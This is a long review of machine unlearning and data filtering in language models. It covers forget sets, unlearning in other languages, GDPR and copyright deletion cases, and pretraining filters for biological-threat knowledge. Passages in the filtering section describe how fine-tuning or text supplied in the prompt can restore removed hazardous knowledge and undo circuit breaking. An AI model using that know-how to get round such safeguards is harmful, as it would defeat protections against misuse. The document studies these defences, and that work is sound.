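The membership test suggests that RMU mostly suppressed information. The attack distinguished the deleted document from unseen text almost as well as before unlearning, although the model answered far fewer questions about it. Seven of the other methods made the opposite error, making the deleted document look less like training text than it did under the reference model. That could also be a privacy problem, since someone who has the text might notice that the model assigns it an unusually low probability.

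The researchers found a similar pattern with a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They also found it when they deleted two documents at once, though shared facts survived better in that test. *BLUR* (2025) reports a related problem in which popular unlearning methods do poorly on retained information when a question mixes it with information from the forget set.

Jeung and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such a clean setting are unlikely to succeed on real data. This is convincing for separating unique facts from shared ones, but less so for predicting how much damage well-known facts would suffer. Shared facts are usually repeated more often than unique ones in real data, but they were not in this test.

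### Why common facts are harder to unlearn

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether a fact is harder to unlearn when the training data repeats it. They object that most research treats unlearning the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada the same way as unlearning the first author's phone number.

Researchers trained small models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. About a sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies as the others, with the same facts in varied wording. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, to learn how to answer questions. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on questions about the other half, with little difference between people who had more biographies and those who had fewer.

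Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one type of detail at a time, such as employers, using only questions and answers. They tested the models with the same kind of question and with unfinished biographies. After gradient ascent on the smallest model, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, but on unfinished biographies the model scored about 20 percentage points higher for the frequently described people. Larger models kept more of the biographical information even as they stopped answering the questions.

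Training a model to reply "I don't know" hardly affected what it had stored. Its score on unfinished biographies stayed at or above 98% for both groups. Anyone who tested that model only with questions would have concluded that it had forgotten the facts.

The researchers repeated the test on facts that OLMo-7B, an open model, had learned in ordinary training. They counted how often the two parts of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training data. France and Paris appeared together about 18.4 million times, and Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, 44,341 times. The researchers made the model unlearn either common or less common facts about capitals, book authors and various Wikipedia subjects.

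The model forgot the less common facts more thoroughly than the common ones for a similar loss of general performance. Even when it stopped answering questions about the common facts, it could still judge whether a proposed answer was true or false, scoring at least 99% as well as before unlearning.

The invented biographies are stronger evidence than the capitals, because the researchers controlled how often each person appeared. Famous capitals may resist unlearning for other reasons, such as the many related facts a model has learned about them. Even in the "less common" group, the median capital appeared near its country's name 4,897 times, so the experiment provides little evidence about unlearning a phone number that appeared in one newsletter.

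Krishnan and colleagues count a fact's survival as a failure because they wanted the model to forget it. For someone deleting one page about Paris, the same resistance is helpful because it makes a clumsy method less likely to destroy what the model learned from millions of other pages. Facts with moderate support, such as a local scandal that four newspapers covered, are in greater danger. They are closer to the facts about the shared professors, whom the model knew from only a handful of profiles.

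### From a song to a forget set

Both experiments began with a known list of documents or facts. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song can supply the lyrics, but not a list of the training documents that contain them. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, study how to turn such a request into a forget set. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books.

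Lines from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in a newspaper report about a flash mob, a restaurant review, a list of chat-up lines and a Python file. In one collection used to train the OLMo 3 models, at least 147 documents contained some of the lyrics. Runs of five or more words from these documents covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of 25 or more covered 56.4%. The search for exact matches missed paraphrases, translations and lines with different punctuation, so the song probably appears more widely than these figures show. As with OLMoTrace, a match does not prove that a document influenced the model.

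Lyrics can also be older than the song. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and about a fifth of its lyrics appeared, in runs of at least seven words, in a collection that predates its release. Deleting every copy of the song would leave the poem. Models can also predict some lyrics without having seen the song. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, although it came out after they were trained. Its chorus is so repetitive that the prompt nearly contained the answer.

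For the main test, Jha and colleagues selected 50 works that a model could partly recite, or 38 for one model that could recite fewer. They gave the model 100 characters of a work and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least 0.001. They then built forget sets with three searches, two using BM25 keyword search on different collections and one looking for exact matches. They ran SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, on each forget set.

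Averaged over six models, these forget sets reduced the number of extractable passages by only 20.5% to 21.6% in the works requested for removal, and by slightly more, 23.4% to 26.2%, in other works. When the researchers instead used every passage of the requested works as the forget set, the number fell by 99.4% in those works, but also by 86.3% in the others.

A general drop in lyric recitation is a poor response to a request about 50 works, even if a developer might welcome it, because a model retrained without those works would still recite the others. The setup may have encouraged this result, since the retain set consisted of Wikipedia text and gave the model no training to keep reciting other songs. A retain set with other lyrics might make the method more selective, but it may not help much, given that extra retain weight had limited benefit in the test with professors.

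The 99.4% also needs qualification because the forget set contained the same passages that the researchers used for testing and was much larger than the others. For the largest model, it had 67,323 passages, compared with 2,737 from one of the keyword searches, and more passages meant more training steps. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) recommends holding back part of the forget set for testing, which would show whether a model has forgotten a song or only the excerpts used for unlearning.

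The unlearning method mattered as much as the search. The next table compares three methods on the forget sets from one BM25 search. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself in which the correct next word is much less probable. The figures are averages over three models, so the SimNPO figure is lower than the six-model average above.

| Method | Reduction in requested works | Reduction in other works | Change on general tests |
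|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |

RMU's average obscures large differences between models. RMU removed 97% of the extractable passages from Llama 3.1 8B but almost none from the other two models, and nearly all the decline on general tests was in Llama. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another, even with a forget set from the same search.

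Keyword search found enough text for UNDIAL to suppress the songs, so the search alone does not explain SimNPO's weak results. But no combination was selective. Liu and colleagues also showed by retraining that a model may still complete a passage even if it never trained on exact copies of it.

Adding more text to the forget set to cover the gaps risks damaging the retain set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) separates the effect of text that a model has memorized from that of text it has never seen. Under gradient ascent, the unseen text caused most of the damage to the retain set. The parameter changes that made memorized text less probable had little effect on retained text, while those for unseen text interfered with it heavily. This is also a practical reason not to change the model when it has learned nothing specific from a document.

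### Facts that survive in another language

Translations are easy to leave out of a forget set. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors in ten languages. They then applied unlearning to two of the authors in one language and tested the model in all ten.

Unlearning in English with a method that combines gradient ascent and training on the retain set reduced the probability of the correct English answers almost to zero. The same answers kept 25% of their original probability in French, 50% in Russian and 88% in Hindi. These are probabilities per token, so the probability of a complete answer could fall considerably more. NPO reduced the probabilities less, leaving 26% in English, 71% in French and 98% in Hindi.

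One of the invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, the model named a made-up award when asked in English and the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it did not give the right answer in either language.

Such asymmetry was common. With a variant of the first method, unlearning in English left the Russian answers with 38% of their original probability, while unlearning in Russian left the English answers with only 20%. Transfer tended to be stronger between languages with similar grammar, but the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40). *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also found stronger transfer between languages that share a script or family, and attributed the asymmetry to how much of each language a model saw in pretraining.

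Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning in one language cannot guarantee forgetting in others. That is right if the aim is to make the model forget the author. But their model had also trained on the French version of each answer, which the English forget set did not include. If someone had asked to delete only the English document, a model retrained without it would probably still have named the Prix Goncourt in French. It might also have given the answer in English, by transfer from the other nine languages.

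The same researchers got much broader transfer when they used English questions to discourage national stereotypes. The model chose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. But they had trained it to prefer the answer "Unknown" for a whole class of questions, and a general habit like this may carry over between languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

### Correct deletion or failed deletion?

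If a model can still produce a fact after the developer deletes a document that states it, the developer can say that the model learned the fact from other documents, and the requester can reply that nothing has changed. Either may be right, depending on what the requester asked for.

The developer can argue, as Yoon and colleagues do, that the model is drawing on documents the company was entitled to use. The newspaper's request, for example, gives the developer no reason to remove the model's knowledge of an event that an encyclopedia also describes.

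The requester's best objection is that they may not know about every copy of the phone number. A developer that deletes only the club newsletter and leaves a directory site that copied the number has followed the wording of the request but ignored its obvious purpose.

This objection is stronger for copies than for independent sources. The directory site's listing exists only because of the newsletter, so a developer can reasonably treat a request about one as covering the other. The encyclopedia's editors could have learned about the earthquake from many sources. A developer could include copies and near-duplicates in the forget set by default, and leave out documents that state the same fact independently unless the requester asks to remove the fact itself. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, as when ten websites paraphrase a single news report.

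When an unlearning request does name a fact, unlearning fails if the model still knows that fact, no matter where it learned it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) requires that the model not reveal the fact when someone rephrases the question, asks indirectly, or could infer the answer from other facts the model still knows. The model should also keep all its other knowledge. For the *Challenger* disaster, that includes other facts about the *Challenger* shuttle and about the *Columbia* disaster.

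The table applies these distinctions to four requests.

| Request | What may survive | What would be a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove this article from the model" | Facts that other documents independently support | The model still has facts or wording that only the article could have taught it |
| "Stop reproducing this song" | Facts about the song, its plot and its author | The model still produces the lyrics, even if it learned them from a restaurant review |
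| "Remove my phone number" | General knowledge of what phone numbers look like | The model links the number to the person in response to any realistic prompt |
| "Make the model forget this event" | Facts about other events | The model still knows about the event in any wording or language |

The song shows why neither reading works for every request. Even if a developer removed the canonical lyrics perfectly, the model might still recite the chorus, because 146 other documents quote parts of it. The developer would have deleted the document correctly without helping the songwriter. For this request, the developer may do better to block the lyrics in the model's output, as long as it doesn't describe this as removal.

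### Evidence a developer could offer

A developer who claims that the model learned a fact elsewhere should have to support that claim, because it is a convenient excuse. The most useful evidence is what happened to details found only in the deleted document. For the earthquake article, one such detail could be the name of a witness whom no other report mentions. If the model could give the name before unlearning and no longer can, but can still describe the earthquake, the result is consistent with a correct deletion. If it can still do both, the method has probably failed, even if the encyclopedia also describes the earthquake. If it could never give the name, this check can't show whether the deletion worked.

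The developer should also identify retained documents that state the surviving fact. Finding only one is weak evidence that the fact survived because of retained documents, since a model may fail to learn a fact that only a few documents state. The shared professors are not typical, because the reference model trained on four profiles of each professor in each of its five passes.

Without retraining the model, the developer could test it on other facts of the same kind that have about as many supporting documents as the surviving fact has after the deletion. If the model gets nine in ten of them right, the fact's survival is unsurprising. If it gets only one in ten right, the fact more likely survived because the unlearning method didn't remove what the deleted document had contributed. This test gives a probability rather than proof, and it depends on how well the search for supporting documents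 finds paraphrases and translations.

Developers need a wider set of tests to support a claim that a model has forgotten something. Krishnan and colleagues used unfinished biographies and true-or-false questions to find information that ordinary questions had missed, and information about the Prix Goncourt reappeared in French. For a song or a book, the developer should test passages that were not in the forget set and report how many attempts it made. It should also test other works and related facts, because a model that had lost its knowledge of every song would pass any test for forgetting the target song.

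The requester can try prompts on the finished model but can't verify which documents remain in the corpus or how the model answered before unlearning. An independent auditor could check both if the developer kept the earlier version of the model and let the auditor search the training data. That version would still contain the deleted information, and the developer would have to store it at least until the audit was finished.

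## Deletion requests in law: published works, private individuals and public figures

European data protection law covers information about a person, and copyright covers an author's expression, so the law rarely treats a particular training document as the thing to delete. The information or expression can be spread over many documents, so a company can delete the one someone complained about and still have legal obligations to that person. The company may also have good legal grounds to refuse a request, even if the deletion would be easy.

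### The right to erasure and its limits

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organization to erase personal data about them. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, no matter who wrote it or where the organization found it. The person whose phone number appears in the club newsletter can rely on Article 17 even though the club's secretary wrote the newsletter. Their request also covers any copy of the number that the developer collected from a directory site, but not the report on the summer barbecue, unless the report mentions them. A newspaper couldn't use Article 17 to withdraw an article, because the right belongs to the people the article is about.

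The right applies only under certain conditions, such as when the organization no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent, or the organization processed the data unlawfully. Companies that train models on web pages usually claim a "legitimate interest" in doing so instead of asking for consent. People can then object under Article 21, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh their interests.

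Even then, Article 17 does not require erasure when an organization needs the data to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information. This exception is the main obstacle for a politician who wants to erase a voting record. Other exceptions cover legal obligations, public health, archives and research, and legal claims.

Article 16 adds a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. For a language model, correction and erasure can require opposite changes. Removing documents about someone leaves the model with less information, so it may start to guess. To correct a wrong answer, the developer may have to train the model on more documents that state the right one. An organization normally has one month to respond to either request, or up to three in complex cases, which leaves little time to retrain a large model.

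### Removing a link while the page stays

The best-known European ruling on deletion concerned a search engine. In 1998, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security contributions. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google.

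In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine may have to remove links to a page from the results for a person's name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The court applied the directive that preceded the GDPR. It held that the person's privacy generally outweighs the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page through that name, but that the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

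This remedy is narrow, because readers could still find the notices in the newspaper's archive or by searching for other words. A developer can't apply it to what a language model learned about the auction in training, because the model has no list of links from which to remove an entry. The developer can remove the newspaper page from the corpus and retrain, but other pages may describe the same auction. If retraining does remove the fact, the model loses it for every question, including those that don't name Costeja.

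If the page stays online, a developer may also collect it again for its next model's corpus. Google can keep a list of removed links and leave them out of future results. The developer needs a list too, but a list of web addresses would miss copies on other sites. The list would have to describe the information itself, so the developer would have to keep some record of what it promised to erase.

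Some chatbots search the web before they answer. The *Google Spain* remedy fits that part of the service well, because the operator can leave a page out of the results for a name. But the model might still produce the same fact from its training, and if the company removes the fact from the model, a search might bring it back. A deletion request to such a company has to cover both the search results and the model.

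### When a model counts as anonymous

After Ireland's regulator asked for guidance, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024). Regulators therefore have to assess each model separately, and a developer cannot assume that its model contains no personal data just because it contains only parameters.

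A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. A model would presumably fail this test if it produced someone's phone number after a few attempts, but not merely because it contained a string that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract.

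This test does not depend on how much the model relies on any one document. A politician's date of birth may appear on ten thousand pages, and removing any one of them would change nothing. But the model fails the test because the date is so well supported that the model gives it to anyone who asks. Differential privacy for single documents doesn't solve this, because it still lets a model learn facts that appear in many documents, such as the capital of France. Read literally, the opinion implies that hardly any general-purpose chatbot is anonymous, since nearly all of them can name a few presidents. On that reading, the GDPR applies to these chatbots and their developers have to deal with requests, but the chatbots are not unlawful for that reason.

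If a developer used personal data unlawfully in training, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. They may consider what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining could fix the problem.

The EDPB also lists voluntary safeguards. Developers could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. They could accept erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies, and let people report memorized data together with the prompts that produce it. The list also includes output filters and methods that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. The EDPB's listing filters as an extra safeguard doesn't mean it accepts them as erasure, so a developer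 that only filters its output can't cite the opinion as proof that it has complied with Article 17.

### A wrong birth date and an invented crime

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organization based in Vienna, test how these rights apply to false information. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) announced a complaint to the Austrian regulator because ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

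OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. It could block certain prompts, but The Decoder reported that the company saw no way to block the date without filtering out everything else about him. For a public figure, that would hide accurate information that people have good reason to look up.

The second complainant, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, has no public profile in Norway, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the story also included true details, such as his home town and the number and gender of his children. noyb asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the false output and fine-tune the model.

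ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web searches for questions about people. noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model and that nobody can be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. But if no training document described Holmen as a murderer, retraining might not help, because there would be no document to leave out and a new model could generate a similar story from what it learned about crime reports. The false statement would still fall under data protection law, since the EDPB recognizes that a model can produce inaccurate personal data by statistical inference.

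In other cases, many documents support a false statement even though all of them are accurate. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls a German court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it confused him with the people in his articles. Removing those articles from the training data might break the false connection but would also remove much of what the model could correctly say about his work.

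Neither complaint has led to a published ruling on whether blocking is enough. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead in Holmen's case by June 2025, and noyb's case record still listed it as pending in early 2026. In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported only one final decision by a European regulator about the period when ChatGPT launched, a €15 million fine from Italy. A Rome court had just annulled that decision but had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether the court disagreed with the regulator's findings or only with the size of the fine.

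### Removal forms, masked data and blocked names

OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. The company has said on the form that it weighs applicants' privacy against the public's interest in access to information, and that a request does not guarantee removal. This is close to the balance in *Google Spain*, but OpenAI does the weighing itself, at least at first.

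The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* concludes that OpenAI did not give everyone an easily accessible and effective way to access, correct and delete their information. The Canadian regulators' investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes a newer tool that masks personal information before training. OpenAI says the tool masks details that identify private individuals, and that for public figures it masks private information but keeps information that may interest the public. The federal regulator accepted that the tool and OpenAI's other measures may significantly reduce the risk, but it relied on the company's own account of how well they work.

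Masking has an advantage over deleting documents because the tool can remove a phone number from every page where it recognizes one and leave the rest of the text, and nobody has to know how many copies exist. But masking only helps with models that the developer hasn't trained yet, and a mistake about who counts as a public figure could affect every page about that person.

Being related to a public figure does not make someone a public figure. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI agreed to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives who are not public figures themselves.

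Blocking a name is much cruder. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had earlier falsely described as convicted in a bribery scandal. Hood had helped expose the scandal, so the block prevented ChatGPT from giving the true account as well as the false one. It also affected everyone else called Brian Hood. Another blocked name was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

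### Song lyrics inside a model

A songwriter who wants lyrics removed normally relies on copyright, which protects the words of a song but not facts about it. As with a request to remove a phone number, the legal claim extends to copies on other sites, although a short quotation in a review may be lawful.

The Munich Regional Court considered such a claim in November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. The court largely agreed and ordered OpenAI to stop, provide information and pay damages.

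The court also ruled on what the models contained, not only on what they showed users. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o held the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the order covers storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany as well as reproducing them. An output filter would therefore address only part of the ruling. Moving the model to servers in another country might address the storage order without removing anything from the model, but showing the lyrics to German users would still not be acceptable.

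The judges acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a finished model but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies could respond with filters, licences or changes to how they train future versions. To retrain without the lyrics, a company would have to find every document that quotes them, which is hard, given how poorly the forget sets in CleanSlate targeted the requested songs. A filter or a licence would avoid that search, but only the licence would also cover the lyrics stored in the model.

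The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the original authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. MME (2026) explains that the court did not consider the invented changes a serious enough interference with the authors' public and professional lives. Holmen's complaint relies instead on the GDPR's accuracy rule, so this part of the judgment is little guide to his chances.

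The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expected the appeal to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the judgment covers only the nine songs.

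In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes that Getty seems to have been unable to show clearly memorized images and had withdrawn its claim about training. The two courts disagreed about the law, but they were looking at rather different evidence, so one can't infer that an English court would have rejected GEMA's case.

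Lemley and Cooper say US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. They expect courts to treat it as one only if the work is easy to extract. If they are right, unlearning that makes lyrics very hard to extract could change a model's legal position even if traces remain in its parameters. If courts instead counted any model that has memorized a work as a copy, every download of an open model that contains the lyrics would make another copy, even if nobody ever asked the model for the song.

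### Legal status and support

The legal strength of a deletion request depends on who the person is, what the information is and whether the public has an interest in it. The technical difficulty of carrying it out depends largely on how many training documents contain the information. The table combines the two, using the GDPR and the approach in *Google Spain* as a rough guide to the strength of each claim.

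| | Few supporting documents | Many supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | A phone number in one club newsletter: usually a strong claim | A witness named in hundreds of reports about a train crash: depends on the witness's role and the time that has passed |
| Public figure | A home address: usually a strong claim | A career in national politics: usually a weak claim |

Information can move across the table without changing the legal claim. If five hundred gossip sites copy an actor's home address, deleting the original page no longer helps, but the actor still has good reason to want the address removed. A local councillor's career may appear on only three pages. Deleting them would be easy, but it might leave the model with no record of what the councillor did in office. The public would lose more from that than from the deletion of one of ten thousand pages about a president.

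Deleting the newsletter and any copies, then training a new model, would probably satisfy the request about the phone number. Topic-level removal would do much the same, because hardly any other documents connect the number with its owner. Masking only the digits would be better, since the model could still learn from the rest of the newsletter. Until the new model is trained, the developer could block the number in the current model's output. This hardly affects other users, but the number may remain in the parameters, and a developer that has released them publicly can't make other people use its filter.

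Deleting one report does not help the **witness**. Deleting every report would go much further than the witness needs, because everyone else would lose information about the crash. Before training, the developer could mask the witness's name in all the reports and keep everything else. After training, it would have to remove the connection between the name and the crash without changing the rest. The results on DUSK suggest that current unlearning methods are likely to damage related facts in the process.

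An output filter for the witness could imitate *Google Spain* by blocking answers that connect the name to the crash while allowing other answers about the accident. It would have to work for "Who saw the crash?" as well as for questions that contain the name, and it should not block information about other people with the same name. If the witness later became an important figure in a public inquiry, the filter would hide information that people might need to judge the inquiry's findings.

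A developer can treat a politician's **home address** much like the phone number, because voters can usually assess the politician's work without it. If few pages print the address, deleting or masking it is enough, and a filter can cover copies the developer missed. The address is sometimes relevant, for example if the law requires a candidate to live in the district and the candidate seems not to. The developer could then let the model discuss whether the candidate meets the requirement without giving the street and house number.

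Deleting individual documents about the politician's career would have no effect. Removing the whole topic or filtering the politician's name would take away information that voters are entitled to look for, and the filter would also affect other people with the same name. The law will rarely require any of these measures, but the politician can still ask for a correction if the model outputs a wrong date of birth or a false conviction. The developer could have the system look up the correct date in a reliable source each time someone asks, or block only the false claim. Either would leave the rest of the politician's record available.

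## Safety goals that name a topic

A developer may decide that its model should not be able to help anyone make a biological weapon. This goal comes with no document, author or list of facts, whereas a songwriter who wants lyrics removed can supply the lyrics. Someone has to work out which training documents give the model the ability to help. A technical report on a dangerous pathogen is an obvious candidate, but much of the rest of that ability probably comes from textbooks, vaccine research and laboratory manuals written for ordinary purposes.

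The goal is to remove a whole topic, but the developer can remove only the documents it finds, and the model can still learn the same content from the ones it missed.

### What a 99% filter leaves behind

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus state a hazardous fact, and a filter removes 99% of them before training. The remaining hundred may or may not be enough for the model to learn the fact.

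On the curve that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM-176B, accuracy falls from about 55% with 10,000 relevant documents to about 35% with a hundred. This suggests that if the filter removed 99% of those 10,000 documents, the model would still know roughly two-thirds of the facts it would otherwise have learned. The curve compares different facts, though, so a single fact might not follow it. Chang and colleagues estimated how many mentions a model needs to retain a fact from a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and a hundred falls within their very wide range.

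The same filter works much better on a fact that few documents state. The table assumes that the filter has a 1% chance of missing each document, independently of the others.

| Documents that state the fact | Average number missed | Chance that the filter misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |

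A real filter's misses are correlated. A filter that can't process Portuguese may miss every Portuguese page, so even a fact with ten documents could stay in the training data if all ten are in Portuguese. The developer also can't assume that a hundred documents among billions are too few to matter, given what Souly and colleagues found about small numbers of planted documents.

A filter also removes harmless text. If the corpus has 100 million harmless documents and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, it deletes a million harmless documents along with the 9,900 hazardous ones, or about a hundred for each hazardous one. Making the filter stricter to catch the remaining 100 hazardous documents will usually remove more harmless ones too.

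### Training a model without the topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a filter works by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To avoid working with dangerous information, they measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in 2024 about facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 documents that represent the topic.

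The researchers had a language model list key terms from those documents. Their stronger filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. A corpus of this kind has at least hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter must have deleted several hundred times as many documents as the sample contained.

Many of the deleted documents were harmless. A keyword list flags a reminder to cover your cough if it mentions pathogens often enough. In a weaker version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and cleared nearly half. The two-step filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

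All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones were not trained for less time, a difference that complicated the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. When the test scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when shown the options, but that format is easy to exploit. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

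They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP-Bio documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but even that quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. One would expect this if the facts were missing from the filtered models and only blocked in the others.

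In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in the version they published in 2026 that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They think collecting good training material would be harder, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. An attacker who already has suitable material would not face that obstacle.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Given the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a biology paper. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering may therefore give much less protection in a chatbot with web search than in one without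 it, at least for information that is easy to find online.

A study at Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while beneficial capabilities stayed the same. An unofficial summary gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and about 30.8% after. If the questions had four options, guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance was only 8.7 points before filtering, and two-thirds of it (5.8 points) remained afterward.

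The two results are not directly comparable because the filters, tests and models differed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much to miss as little as possible. A narrower filter leaves in more of the neighbouring science, including more documents from which a model could learn the same facts.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A long article on farming may contain two sentences about a dangerous organism. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or delete the rest of the article with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

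Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show much dangerous knowledge, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology. The largest models trained with token filtering did only as well on medical text as models trained on unfiltered text would with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

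The figure of 7,000 calls for some caution because the models reportedly span about two orders of magnitude in computation, so a ratio that large requires extending the trend well below the smallest model. But other tests support the same conclusion. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. They did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

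A large share of the corpus supports medical knowledge, so this result is evidence that wide support does not make removal impossible, though it does require a broader filter. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to flag more text, but the model then loses more harmless text and needs more training to make up for it.

### Knowledge in a removable part

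Another approach is to train on the hazardous documents but control where the model stores the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that reserves some parameters for an unwanted topic. When the model trains on text labelled with that topic, the method restricts learning to those parameters, and the developer deletes them afterwards. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to knowledge of other subjects than either of two ways of filtering the training data. One filter removed only articles classed as biology, and the other also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

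*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from them only part of the time. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned specifically from those papers. A developer could keep the module for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else.

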